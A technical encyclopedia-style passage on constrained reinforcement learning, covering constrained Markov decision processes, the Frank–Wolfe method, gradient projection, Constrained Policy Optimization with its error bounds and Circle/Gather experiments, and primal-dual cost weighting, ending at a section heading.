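# Constrained reinforcement learning by conditional-gradient steps, cost weighting and safety layers

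## Constrained decision problems and their first solution methods, 1956 to 2007

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some measured cost below a limit. For a walking robot, the reward might be the distance covered and the cost the number of falls. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the reward, so a designer who cares about falls has to guess how many metres to subtract for each one. With a constraint, the designer instead sets the tolerable number of falls, and that limit determines the deduction.

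In 1956, Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published the optimisation step that one family of current methods uses. By the end of the 1990s, operations researchers could solve constrained decision problems exactly if the problems were small and every probability was known. It was harder to solve them from experience alone, with a policy too large to write out as a table. Learning algorithms for that task began to appear in the 2000s.

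### Policies, rewards and costs

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step a system is in some state s. The learning program, or agent, chooses an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and passes to a new state, whose probabilities depend only on s and a. A policy π is the rule for choosing: it assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. If these probabilities stay the same over time, the policy is stationary. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

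J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite.

Most algorithms also need a measure of how good a single state or action is. The value function V(s) is the return that the policy earns from s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the return when the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour in s. When the policy is a neural network with weights θ, the policy gradient is the derivative of J with respect to θ. A learning program estimates this gradient from recorded episodes, moves θ a short way along it, and collects new episodes with the changed policy.

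A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) at every step and a cost limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, refer to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph for the theory and allow several costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs, built exactly like J(π). Cost has its own value and advantage functions too. In the most general statement, such as the one in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), π ranges over all policies, including those whose choices depend on the whole history. Under mild technical conditions, though, at least one optimal policy is stationary, and Achiam and colleagues rely on this when they search among stationary policies only.

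### An example with two actions

A simple example has one state and two actions: a safe action with reward 1 and cost 0, and a risky action with reward 3 and cost 1. The expected cost may not exceed 0.4 per step, so the limit on the expected discounted sum of costs is d = 0.4/(1 − γ), or 40 when γ is 0.99.

A policy that plays risky with probability p has an average reward of 1 + 2p per step and an average cost of p. Reward rises with p, so the best policy sets p to the cost limit of 0.4 and earns an average reward of 1.8. Always playing safe earns only 1, while always playing risky earns 3 but has a cost two and a half times the limit.

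At the optimum, the risky action has a reward advantage of 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the safe action has one of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A learner that followed only the reward gradient would therefore keep raising p, the probability of the risky action, until it reached 1. The cost advantages are 0.6 for the risky action and −0.4 for the safe one, so reducing cost requires lowering p. The methods differ mainly in how they use the cost advantages to counter the reward gradient.

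### Limits on averages, on steps and on actions

The limit in a CMDP is an expected-cost constraint, which bounds the cost averaged over whole episodes, so single steps or episodes may exceed it. In the example, the agent could meet the limit exactly by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, taking only risky actions in 40 per cent of episodes and only safe ones in the rest.

A per-step constraint must hold at every state visited. If the limit of 0.4 applied to each step separately, the risky action, with its cost of 1, would be ruled out and the best attainable reward would fall from 1.8 to 1. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the distance between a self-driving car and its neighbours as a typical case, since a safe average distance is not enough if the car comes too close even once.

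Kushwaha and colleagues' other examples include a limit on the torque of a robot's motors. This is an action constraint, a narrower kind of per-step constraint in which the set of allowed actions in each state is known beforehand. They put torque and distance in the same category, but an algorithm has to handle the two differently. It can compare a proposed torque with the motor's rating before acting. To keep a distance between two cars, it also has to predict where both will be after the action, and the prediction may be wrong.

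Some requirements can be rewritten as limits on expected cost. For example, if the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, and failure ends the episode, the expected discounted cost is roughly the probability of failure. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of episodes, generally does not fit this form because that average lacks the linear structure that CMDP theory depends on.

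A policy can meet an expected-cost limit and still be unacceptable at particular steps. Enforcing the limit at every step, however, gives up reward that an average limit would allow (0.8 per step in the example).

### The linear program over occupancy measures

When the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities P are known, a CMDP has an exact solution. The trick is to stop describing a policy by its action probabilities and to describe it by how often it visits each state-action pair. This frequency is the occupancy measure,

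x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies sum to one. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, describe it as known that in finite problems such frequencies determine the costs. Return and cost are both weighted sums of x: J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)/(1 − γ), and likewise for C(π). With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the CMDP becomes the linear program

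maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equation for each state is a conservation law. The visits to s must equal the starts in s plus the arrivals from elsewhere, so that no x can describe behaviour which the system's dynamics rule out. From a solution one reads off the policy by dividing: π(a|s) is x(s, a) over the total for s. (Kushwaha and colleagues use the same x but omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) from return and cost. In the objective this is harmless. In the constraint, with γ = 0.99, it loosens the limit a hundredfold.)

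The result extends well beyond small tabular problems. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that the value of such a program equals the value of the constrained problem, and that randomised stationary policies suffice, even when costs are negative and have no lower bound.

Linearity also explains why an optimal policy may have to randomise. A linear program has an optimum at a corner of the allowed set. Without the cost limit, the corners correspond to deterministic policies, which pick one action in each state, so an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimum. The cost limit cuts this set and creates new corners partway along the edges between deterministic policies. In the example, the uncut set is a line segment from "always safe" to "always risky", and the limit cuts it at 0.4. A single constraint can therefore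 require randomisation, although Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised optima with multiple constraints.

*Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With a single cost limit, an optimal policy therefore needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state, however many states there are, and the example reaches this bound.

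The agent needs to randomise because its policy is required to be stationary. With γ = 0.5, the steps of an episode have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Counting the first step as 0, an agent that takes the risky action on steps 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 and so on has an average cost of exactly 0.4 without randomising. A related general result in the 1996 paper is that there are optimal policies that randomise only up to some step and are deterministic and stationary from then on.

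### The Frank–Wolfe step

The linear program needs the full table of transition probabilities and has one variable for every state-action pair. No such table exists for a robot with continuous joint angles. Learning methods therefore improve a policy in small steps, and they need a way to keep each step inside the allowed set.

A common remedy is to follow the gradient and then project, that is, to replace a point outside the set by the nearest point inside. Projection can be expensive. Frank and Wolfe avoided it by solving only linear problems over the allowed set. Suppose F is a smooth concave function to be maximised over a closed, bounded, convex set K (maximising a concave function is the same as minimising a convex one). From the current point xₖ, the method computes

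vₖ = the point v of K that maximises ∇F(xₖ)·v,

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηₖ) xₖ + ηₖ vₖ, with ηₖ = 2/(k + 2).

The routine that returns vₖ is called the linear oracle. The point xₖ₊₁ lies on the line segment between two allowed points of a convex set, so it is also allowed. In *Conditional Gradient Methods*, Braun, Carderera and colleagues (2022) compare how much computation projection and the linear oracle require. For matrices with a bounded nuclear norm, a set common in recommendation problems, projection takes a full singular value decomposition, whereas the linear oracle needs only one leading eigenvector. The name "conditional gradient" dates from work by Levitin and Polyak in 1966. The literature often uses it interchangeably with "Frank–Wolfe", but Braun and colleagues reserve "conditional gradient" for methods that depart significantly from the original.

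The oracle also supplies a measure of progress at no extra charge. The Frank–Wolfe gap at x is

G(x) = max over v in K of ∇F(x)·(v − x).

A concave function lies below its tangent plane, so G(x) is at least the true shortfall, max F − F(x). A user can therefore stop when G(x) is small, without knowing the optimum.

The convergence rate follows in a few lines, which Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, sets out in full. Let hₖ be the shortfall after k steps, D the diameter of K, and L a constant that bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Smoothness guarantees that a step of size η gains at least ηG(xₖ) − η²LD²/2. Because the gap is at least hₖ,

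hₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηₖ) hₖ + ηₖ² LD²/2,

and induction with ηₖ = 2/(k + 2) gives hₖ ≤ 2LD²/(k + 2) for every k ≥ 1. This is the O(1/k) rate: ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the steps.

In general, no method that accesses K only through a linear oracle can do better. Pokutta illustrates this with the problem of minimising the sum of squares of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The minimum is 1/n, reached when all the numbers are equal. Each oracle call returns a corner, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so k steps can combine at most k + 1 corners, and the value cannot fall below 1/(k + 1). With n = 1,000, the value after nine steps is still at least 0.1, while the minimum is 0.001. The argument gives no useful bound once k reaches n.

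Whether convergence is faster than 1/k depends on the shape of the set and where the optimum lies. Pokutta (2026) proves in *Frank-Wolfe Beyond 1/t Convergence* that on uniformly convex sets, whose boundaries curve everywhere, the shortfall on any fixed smooth convex problem eventually shrinks faster than 1/k. This theorem does not cover the occupancy measures of a finite CMDP, because they form a set with flat faces. The paper also reports a check of the classical bound in the proof language Lean.

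In a CMDP, the return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a single call to the oracle solves the problem. (In the example it returns p = 0.4, and since η₀ = 1 the first step lands there.) The stepwise method becomes useful when the objective is not linear, as when the variables are the weights of a neural network. But then the return is usually not concave either, and the guarantee is weaker. Pokutta's 2023 introduction shows that with a constant step of 1/√(T + 1), the smallest gap in steps 0 to T is at most max{2h₀, LD²}/√(T + 1). A gap of zero means only that no allowed direction offers a first-order improvement. Learning adds further error because the program estimates its gradients from samples. For the convex case, the convergence analysis in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe* (Jaggi, 2013) allows for inexact gradients and approximate answers to the linear subproblems.

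### A price on cost, and three families of methods

Optimisers have another standard device for constraints, which is to put a price on the constrained quantity. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

ℒ(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed cost weight λ, maximising over π is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this maximum. Altman showed in 1998 that, under suitable conditions, the linear programs for the constrained problem and its dual have the same value even when the state space is countably infinite, so the right λ recovers the optimal value of the constrained problem.

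Most later work on learning falls into three families, a grouping taken from the related-work section of *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021). Conditional-gradient methods, for which the paper's example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), maximise a linearised objective subject to the cost limit and update the policy accordingly. Cost-weighting methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward, often learning the weight during training. Safety layers leave the policy's objective unchanged and replace a proposed action, just before execution, with a nearby one that a model predicts to be acceptable.

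Yang and colleagues also list methods for chance constraints, which bound the probability of a bad event, and distinguish their own method, which projects the policy onto the allowed set. They sort the literature in one sentence, without formal definitions, and "conditional gradient" is a loose fit for CPO, which searches a small neighbourhood of the current policy rather than the whole allowed set. More importantly, the families do not all address the same problem. CPO and the cost-weighting methods are typically designed to limit expected cost, whereas safety layers are designed to enforce limits on single steps.

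### Gradient projection, 2007

Before these families developed, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya in Okinawa combined constraints with policy gradients in 2007. Their 2009 book chapter, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, describes the method in detail. The agent maximises the long-run average of one reward while keeping the averages of several others above thresholds. Reversing the signs of these other rewards and their thresholds turns them into costs with upper limits. The algorithm uses gradient projection, which J. B. Rosen developed for nonlinear programming in 1960.

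After each episode the program estimates every average and its gradient with respect to θ. It then collects the active constraints, those whose estimated average has reached or crossed the threshold, and updates

θ ← θ + α₁ P g + α₂ d,

where g is the gradient of the main reward, α₁ and α₂ are learning rates, and d here stands for a restoration move that pushes a violated average back towards its threshold. If N is the matrix whose columns are the gradients of the active constraints, then P = I − N(NᵀN)⁻¹Nᵀ. Multiplying by P strips from g every component that would change an active constraint to first order, so the policy slides along the boundary. When no constraint is active, P is the identity, d is zero, and the update is a plain policy-gradient step.

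Uchibe and Doya tested this on a problem with three states, three actions and three constraints, in 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. The method met the constraints very early in training and then found the optimal policy. They compared it with two simpler rules. One switched between the gradients of the main reward and of the constraints, depending on which constraints were broken. It satisfied the constraints more slowly and never maximised the main reward, because it rarely followed that reward's gradient. The other added all four rewards together, which is equivalent to a fixed penalty with every weight set to one. It earned the most main reward of the three methods but broke one of the constraints.

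In a second simulation, a two-jointed arm earned reward for approaching objects, but one of them, a star, was aversive. With the constraint thresholds at zero, the arm touched the star early in training and learned to avoid it only after about 1,000 episodes. Raising one threshold to 0.5 made the arm touch the single rewarding object and abandon the rest, so the outcome depended heavily on a threshold the experimenter had to pick. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) also ran the approach on three small wheeled robots in an arena of six metres by five. All three robots learned to forage for battery packs after about 130 minutes, but they took a long time to learn avoidance, which Uchibe and Doya attributed to the slow policy-gradient algorithm.

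The thousand episodes with the star point to the method's main weakness. As Achiam and colleagues object, gradient projection enforces constraints that are already active and cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. In the two-action example, suppose the policy's only parameter, p, is 0.35 and each gradient step adds 0.1. The expected cost is still below the limit of 0.4, so the active set is empty and the program takes the full step to 0.45. The restoration move begins to bring p back only after the next batch of episodes, which the agent collects with a policy over the limit. A smaller step reduces the overshoot but slows learning, and the update still does not compare the next policy's cost with the limit before the agent runs it.

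## Constrained Policy Optimization and the linearised step, 2017

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) for neural-network policies with thousands of weights. Unlike gradient projection, CPO predicts the next policy's cost before the agent runs that policy, and it looks only for steps whose predicted cost stays within the limit. The prediction must come from episodes recorded with the old policy, so it is reliable only if the new policy behaves much like the old one. CPO therefore also limits the size of each policy change.

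### Predicting the cost of a policy before running it

Let ρ_π(s) be the discounted frequency with which policy π visits state s, which is the occupancy measure summed over actions. An identity from work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002 gives the exact difference in return between a new policy π′ and an old policy π:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s, a) ]/(1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

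Here A is the advantage function of the old policy. The same identity holds for cost, with the old policy's cost advantage A_C in place of A.

The difficulty is ρ_π′, because the agent has no record of the states that π′ will visit. CPO draws the states from ρ_π instead, which gives the approximation

C(π′) ≈ C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ]/(1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ_π and a from π′.

The right-hand side is the surrogate for the new cost. A program can estimate it from old episodes by multiplying the cost advantage of each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one.

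In the two-action example the surrogate is exact, because there is only one state and every policy visits it equally often. At p = 0.35 the cost advantages are 0.65 for the risky action and −0.35 for the safe one. For a new probability p′ the average advantage is 0.65p′ − 0.35(1 − p′) = p′ − 0.35, and adding the current cost of 0.35 gives a predicted cost per step of p′. A learner that checks this prediction stops at 0.4, whereas gradient projection reached 0.45.

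With many states there is an error, because a different action in one state changes which states come later. Achiam and colleagues bound it as follows. Let ε be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of π′. The error is then at most ε/(1 − γ) times the sum over states of |ρ_π′(s) − ρ_π(s)|. That sum is in turn at most

2γ/(1 − γ) · E[ D_TV(s) ], with s drawn from ρ_π,

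where D_TV(s), the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in s. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because one changed action can affect all the steps that follow.

The last step replaces D_TV by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) log( π′(a|s)/π(a|s) ),

another measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero only when they are equal. Pinsker's inequality states that D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2). Writing D for the average of D_KL(s) over the states that the old policy visits, the result is

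C(π′) ≤ C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ]/(1 − γ) + √2 γε√D/(1 − γ)².

The return has a matching lower bound, with the last term subtracted. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state, which a program cannot measure by sampling. These bounds use the average divergence, which is never larger and which a program can estimate from the recorded episodes.

### From a penalty to a trust region

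An algorithm that maximised the lower bound on the return while keeping the upper bound on the cost below the limit d would guarantee that the return never falls and the cost never exceeds d. If the first policy satisfies the cost constraint, the problem always has a solution, because leaving the policy unchanged gives zero divergence.

The steps would be tiny, however. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the factor in front of √D is about 14,000. If the policy is 10 below its cost limit and the surrogate predicts no change in cost, the divergence D can be at most (10/14,000)², or about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

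CPO gives up the penalty and caps the divergence at a fixed number δ:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to C(πₖ) + E[ A_C(s, a) ]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D ≤ δ,

where πₖ is the current policy and the expectations use its states. The policies with D ≤ δ form the trust region. The idea came from an algorithm for problems without constraints, which John Schulman and colleagues had described in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) (TRPO). CPO's experiments used δ = 0.01, about 20,000 times the divergence in the calculation above. In the two-action example, this trust region would let p rise from 0.35 to about 0.418, so the cost limit stops the step first.

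### The linearised problem and its solution

For a neural network even this problem is too expensive to solve directly. When δ is small, CPO can replace the return and the cost by their linear approximations at the current weights θₖ. It replaces the divergence by a quadratic, since both the divergence and its gradient are zero at θₖ. With Δ = θ − θₖ for the step, the problem becomes

maximise gᵀΔ

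subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here g is the gradient of the surrogate return and b is the gradient of the surrogate cost. The number c = C(πₖ) − d is the current policy's excess cost over the limit, and it is negative when the cost is below the limit. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average divergence and is also known as the Fisher information matrix.

The solution needs two multipliers, a cost weight λ for the cost limit and a number κ for the trust region. (Achiam and colleagues write ν for the cost weight and λ for the other one.) Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

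Δ = H⁻¹(g − λb)/κ.

This has the same form as a cost-weighting step, since the program follows the reward gradient minus λ times the cost gradient. But CPO works out λ afresh at every update, from the current excess and the two gradients. With a single cost limit there is a formula for it. Let q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the solution lies on the boundary of both constraints, then

κ = √( (q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + κc)/s.

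If the best step within the trust region meets the cost limit, λ is zero, κ is √(q/2δ), and the step is the same as TRPO's.

In a worked example with two weights, H is the identity matrix, δ = 0.5, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and c = 0. The trust region is a circle of radius 1, and the policy is exactly at its cost limit. If the limit is ignored, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), which would raise the predicted cost by 0.71. When the limit is applied, q = 2 and r = s = 1, so κ = 1 and λ = 1, and the step is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). This step leaves the predicted cost unchanged but reduces the linearised gain in return from 1.41 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other values of c.

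| Current excess c | Cost weight λ | Step Δ | Predicted change in return | Predicted excess afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | −0.29 |
| −0.5 | 0.42 | (0.50, 0.87) | 1.37 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | (−0.50, 0.87) | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | no solution | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | 1 |

Gradient projection would also choose the direction (0, 1) when c = 0. The two methods differ at c = −0.5, where a gradient-projection step of length 1 would overshoot the limit by 0.21, while CPO would stop at the limit.

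The dual problem printed in the CPO paper contains half the trust-region term that the problem above implies, so anyone implementing CPO from the paper should check that formula. With c = 0, a program that followed it literally would take the step (0, 0.71) instead of (0, 1). The doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) reprints the formula unchanged.

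### Line search, recovery and cost shaping

For a real policy, H⁻¹ is the hardest part to compute. The network that controlled a four-legged robot in the 2017 experiments had roughly 4,500 weights, so H would have about 20 million entries. CPO uses the conjugate gradient method, as *Trust Region Policy Optimization* did, to solve the equation Hx = g approximately using only products of H with vectors, so the program never has to store or invert H. The step still takes considerable computation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that in TRPO each iteration of the solver needs another such product, and that the amount of computation grows with the size of the policy and the batch of data.

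The solution of the linearised problem may violate the constraints of the surrogate problem. CPO therefore evaluates the surrogate cost and the divergence at the proposed weights, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. TRPO has a similar line search, because without it the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined its performance. The search can detect errors from linearisation but not errors from using the old policy's states, because the agent collects no new episodes during the search.

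Sometimes no step in the trust region meets the limit. This happens when c is positive and c²/s exceeds 2δ, as in the last row of the table. CPO then ignores reward and takes the recovery step

Δ = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b,

which lowers the linearised cost as far as the trust region allows. A line search follows here too. In the table the recovery step halves the excess from 2 to 1 and gives up 1 unit of return. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction as the limit of CPO's ordinary step as the allowed part of the trust region shrinks to nothing. They give this rule for a single constraint only.

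Cost shaping adds a margin of safety. In the experiments the basic cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, so it doesn't rise as the agent approaches danger. A small neural network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the simplest agent, 20 for the others). CPO adds this probability to the cost and applies the limit d to the sum. Since the probability is never negative, a policy that keeps the shaped cost below d also keeps the original cost below d. The prediction also spreads the rare cost signal over the steps before an unsafe state, which makes the cost gradient easier to estimate.

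### How large a violation the guarantee permits

If the program solves the surrogate problem exactly, the error bound turns into a bound on the cost of the next policy:

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Achiam and colleagues present CPO as having "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and this inequality is the guarantee. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it permits an excess of 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the inequality rules out nothing with these values. It would exclude some outcomes only if ε fell below roughly 0.07.

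Setting ε to 1 is not especially pessimistic, because cost advantages in such a problem can be almost as large as 100 and ε is a maximum over all states. The trust region restricts only the average divergence, so a policy may change drastically in a state that it seldom visits. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted excess to about 5,600ε, compared with a largest possible total of 200 and cost limits of 10 or less. Reducing the excess to 10 in the first calculation would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which means taking the same tiny steps that made the penalised version impractical.

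The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which every changed action leads to the states where the prediction is most wrong. Real errors can be far smaller. The surrogate matches the true cost to first order, so for small steps its error shrinks roughly with the square of the step size. This is a good reason to expect CPO to stay near the limit, but it does not establish how near. The bound also assumes exact advantages, while a program has only estimates.

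Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, state that their extension of CPO has both weaknesses, since its bound grows as γ approaches 1 and leaves out estimation error. They also tested CPO with a cost of 1 for any episode whose total cost passed a threshold, and a limit that allowed this in 2 per cent of episodes. Over the second half of training, CPO passed the threshold in an average of 3.0 per cent of episodes on a simulated four-legged robot with a battery budget, 6.0 per cent on a navigation task and 4.1 per cent on a small grid with icy tiles, with 30 random seeds each. Their method averaged below 2 per cent on all three, but its reward on the robot was 81, against 203 for CPO. The test is hard for CPO because violations are rare, so each batch contains few from which to estimate c and b.

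### Whether CPO is a conditional-gradient method

Yang and colleagues call CPO a conditional-gradient method, but the label fits only its subproblem, where CPO maximises a linear function over an allowed set, as Frank–Wolfe does. Frank–Wolfe keeps one fixed set K, whereas CPO uses a small region around the current weights, cut by a linear approximation of the cost limit, and recomputes both at every update. Frank–Wolfe also moves only part of the way to the subproblem's solution, whereas CPO moves all the way unless the line search shortens the step.

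The more serious difference is that CPO's iterates may leave the true allowed set, while Frank–Wolfe iterates stay inside K because K is convex. The allowed occupancy measures of a CMDP form a convex set, but the allowed weights of a neural network generally do not, so even a point halfway between two allowed sets of weights may break the limit. CPO's linear approximation can also admit weights whose true cost is too high. CPO therefore needs a recovery step.

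Khademi and Silveti-Falls (2025), in *Adaptive Conditional Gradient Descent*, distinguish conditional gradient from normalised steepest descent, which applies to problems without constraints and steps directly in the direction the oracle returns for a unit ball. Normalised steepest descent is the more exact name for CPO's step when the cost limit does not bind, and H sets the shape of the ball.

When the limit does bind, CPO most closely resembles successive linear programming with a trust region. *An Adaptive Short-Step Variant of BroxGD with Linear Convergence under Quadratic Growth* (Kolzenburg and Richtárik, 2026) traces one form of this method to 1996. Each step minimises a linear function over the part of a convex set that lies within a ball around the current point. The paper's own variant moves only part of the way to that minimiser, and it coincides with a standard version of Frank–Wolfe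 if the ball covers the whole set. CPO uses a small ball, takes full steps, and approximates the allowed set as well as the objective.

Frank–Wolfe's O(1/k) guarantee does not apply to CPO. Its proof assumes a fixed convex set, a concave objective and steps that get shorter. CPO's linearised solution normally lies on the edge of the trust region, so the proposed step has full length even close to an optimum, and only the line search can shorten it.

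CPO uses the conjugate gradient method to solve a system of linear equations, and it would remain the same algorithm if it inverted H in some other way. The method is unrelated to the label "conditional gradient".

### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO in simulation on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving fast along a circle, but each step outside a strip incurs a cost of 1. The circle has a radius of 10 or 15 units, while the strip extends only 2.5 or 3 units to either side of the centre. There are no walls, so the agent can learn where the strip ends only through the cost. In Gather, each apple brings a reward of 10 and each bomb a cost of 1.

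The agents were a point mass with 2 controls, a four-legged "ant" with 8, and a simple humanoid with 10. The humanoid did only the Circle task.

| Task | Seeds | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Cost limit d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 5 | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 5 | 15 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
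| Ant-Gather | 10 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.2 |

One baseline was TRPO, which ignores cost. It broke the limit in every task, so the limits did restrict what the agents could earn. The other was a primal-dual method that changes its cost weight after each update by

λ ← max{0, λ + α(C(πₖ) − d)}.

It used the same trust region and line search as CPO, so the comparison isolates how each method chooses λ. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates α of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which performed better.

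CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit in the two point-mass tasks. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then rose sharply because the weight on the cost, which had been adequate for a slow ant, was too small for a fast one. At α = 0.01, the weight rises by only 0.1 per update even when the policy is 10 units over the limit, whereas CPO can raise it as far as necessary in a single update.

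When the primal-dual method started with a high weight of 1,000 in the point-mass tasks, its policies met the limit but could lose a substantial part of their return.

These comparisons appear as learning curves, with no table of final values, and in every task except Point-Gather the cost curves show the shaped cost. A separate test on the ant tasks measured the original cost with and without shaping. CPO came close to meeting the limit without shaping, and shaping corrected almost all of the remaining error. The learned safety margin therefore contributed, along with the constrained step, to how well CPO met the limit in the main results.

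CPO also needed tuning for the ant and the humanoid. Achiam and colleagues had to reduce a parameter that controls how far ahead the estimator of cost advantages looks. At its highest setting, the estimator made the cost gradient b much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. One possible explanation is that, in the linearised problem, overestimating b makes a small correction look sufficient when a policy is over its limit.

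The last experiment compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 in Ant-Circle, using TRPO to maximise reward minus the weighted cost. (The 2017 paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which the thesis corrects to a minus.) With a weight of 1, the ant pursued reward and incurred a very high cost. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. The best policy in the two-action example switches in a similar way, from always playing risky at weights below 2 to always playing safe at weights above 2. Achiam and colleagues tried no weight between 1 and 5, so one in that range might have worked for the ant. Testing each weight would have required a full training run, whereas CPO reached the chosen limit without such a search.

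The evidence that CPO outperforms fixed penalties is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms learned weights, which comes from two tasks and one simple updating rule. By 2021 Achiam had become more cautious about the comparison with learned weights. The thesis keeps the original curves but calls the story "complicated", and then discusses Safety Gym, a later benchmark that exposed CPO's limits.

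## Weighting the cost inside the reward, 2018 and 2019

Cost-weighting methods keep a cost weight, λ, from one update to the next, whereas CPO computes a new weight at every update and then discards it. They subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. The designer can fix λ before training or let the program adjust it until the cost meets the limit.

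### Fixed and learned weights in the two-action example

With a cost weight of λ, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky action 3 − λ, which is why the learner switches from always risky to always safe at λ = 2. At exactly 2, both actions are worth 1, so every probability p of playing risky earns the same weighted reward, and nothing in that reward favors the optimal p = 0.4. No fixed weight, including λ = 2, reliably produces the best policy here.

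The primal-dual rule, CPO's baseline in the Circle and Gather experiments, changes the weight during training. Here it adds η(cost − d) to λ after every round and keeps λ from falling below zero, where η is the weight's learning rate and d is the limit of 0.4 per round. With η = 0.5, a risky round raises λ by 0.3 and a safe round lowers it by 0.2. Starting from λ = 0, the learner plays risky for seven rounds, until λ reaches 2.1. It then plays safe (λ falls to 1.9), risky (2.2) and safe (2.0). At 2.0 it may choose either action, but it takes the other action in the next round, which returns λ to 2.1. The cycle therefore lasts five rounds, two of them risky. Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.4 and the average reward is 1.8, the best possible within the limit, although each round costs either 0 or 1.

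The first seven rounds each exceed the limit by 0.6, for a total of 4.2. This equals 2.1/0.5 because, as long as λ never reaches zero, its total rise is η times the total excess cost. If λ stays bounded, the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as training continues. But the learner never makes up for the early excess, because λ keeps fluctuating around 2.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best weight is zero when the cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when it is above. The gradual update matters because a program that solved for the weight exactly would jump between these extremes.

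A neural network cannot switch from always safe to always risky in one round, so its cycle is a slow oscillation. The probability p rises while the weight λ is below 2, even after p has passed 0.4, and λ rises while p is above 0.4. As a result, p peaks when λ reaches 2, and λ peaks later, when p has fallen back to 0.4. Because λ is still above 2 at that point, p keeps falling.

### From Borkar's actor-critic to RCPO

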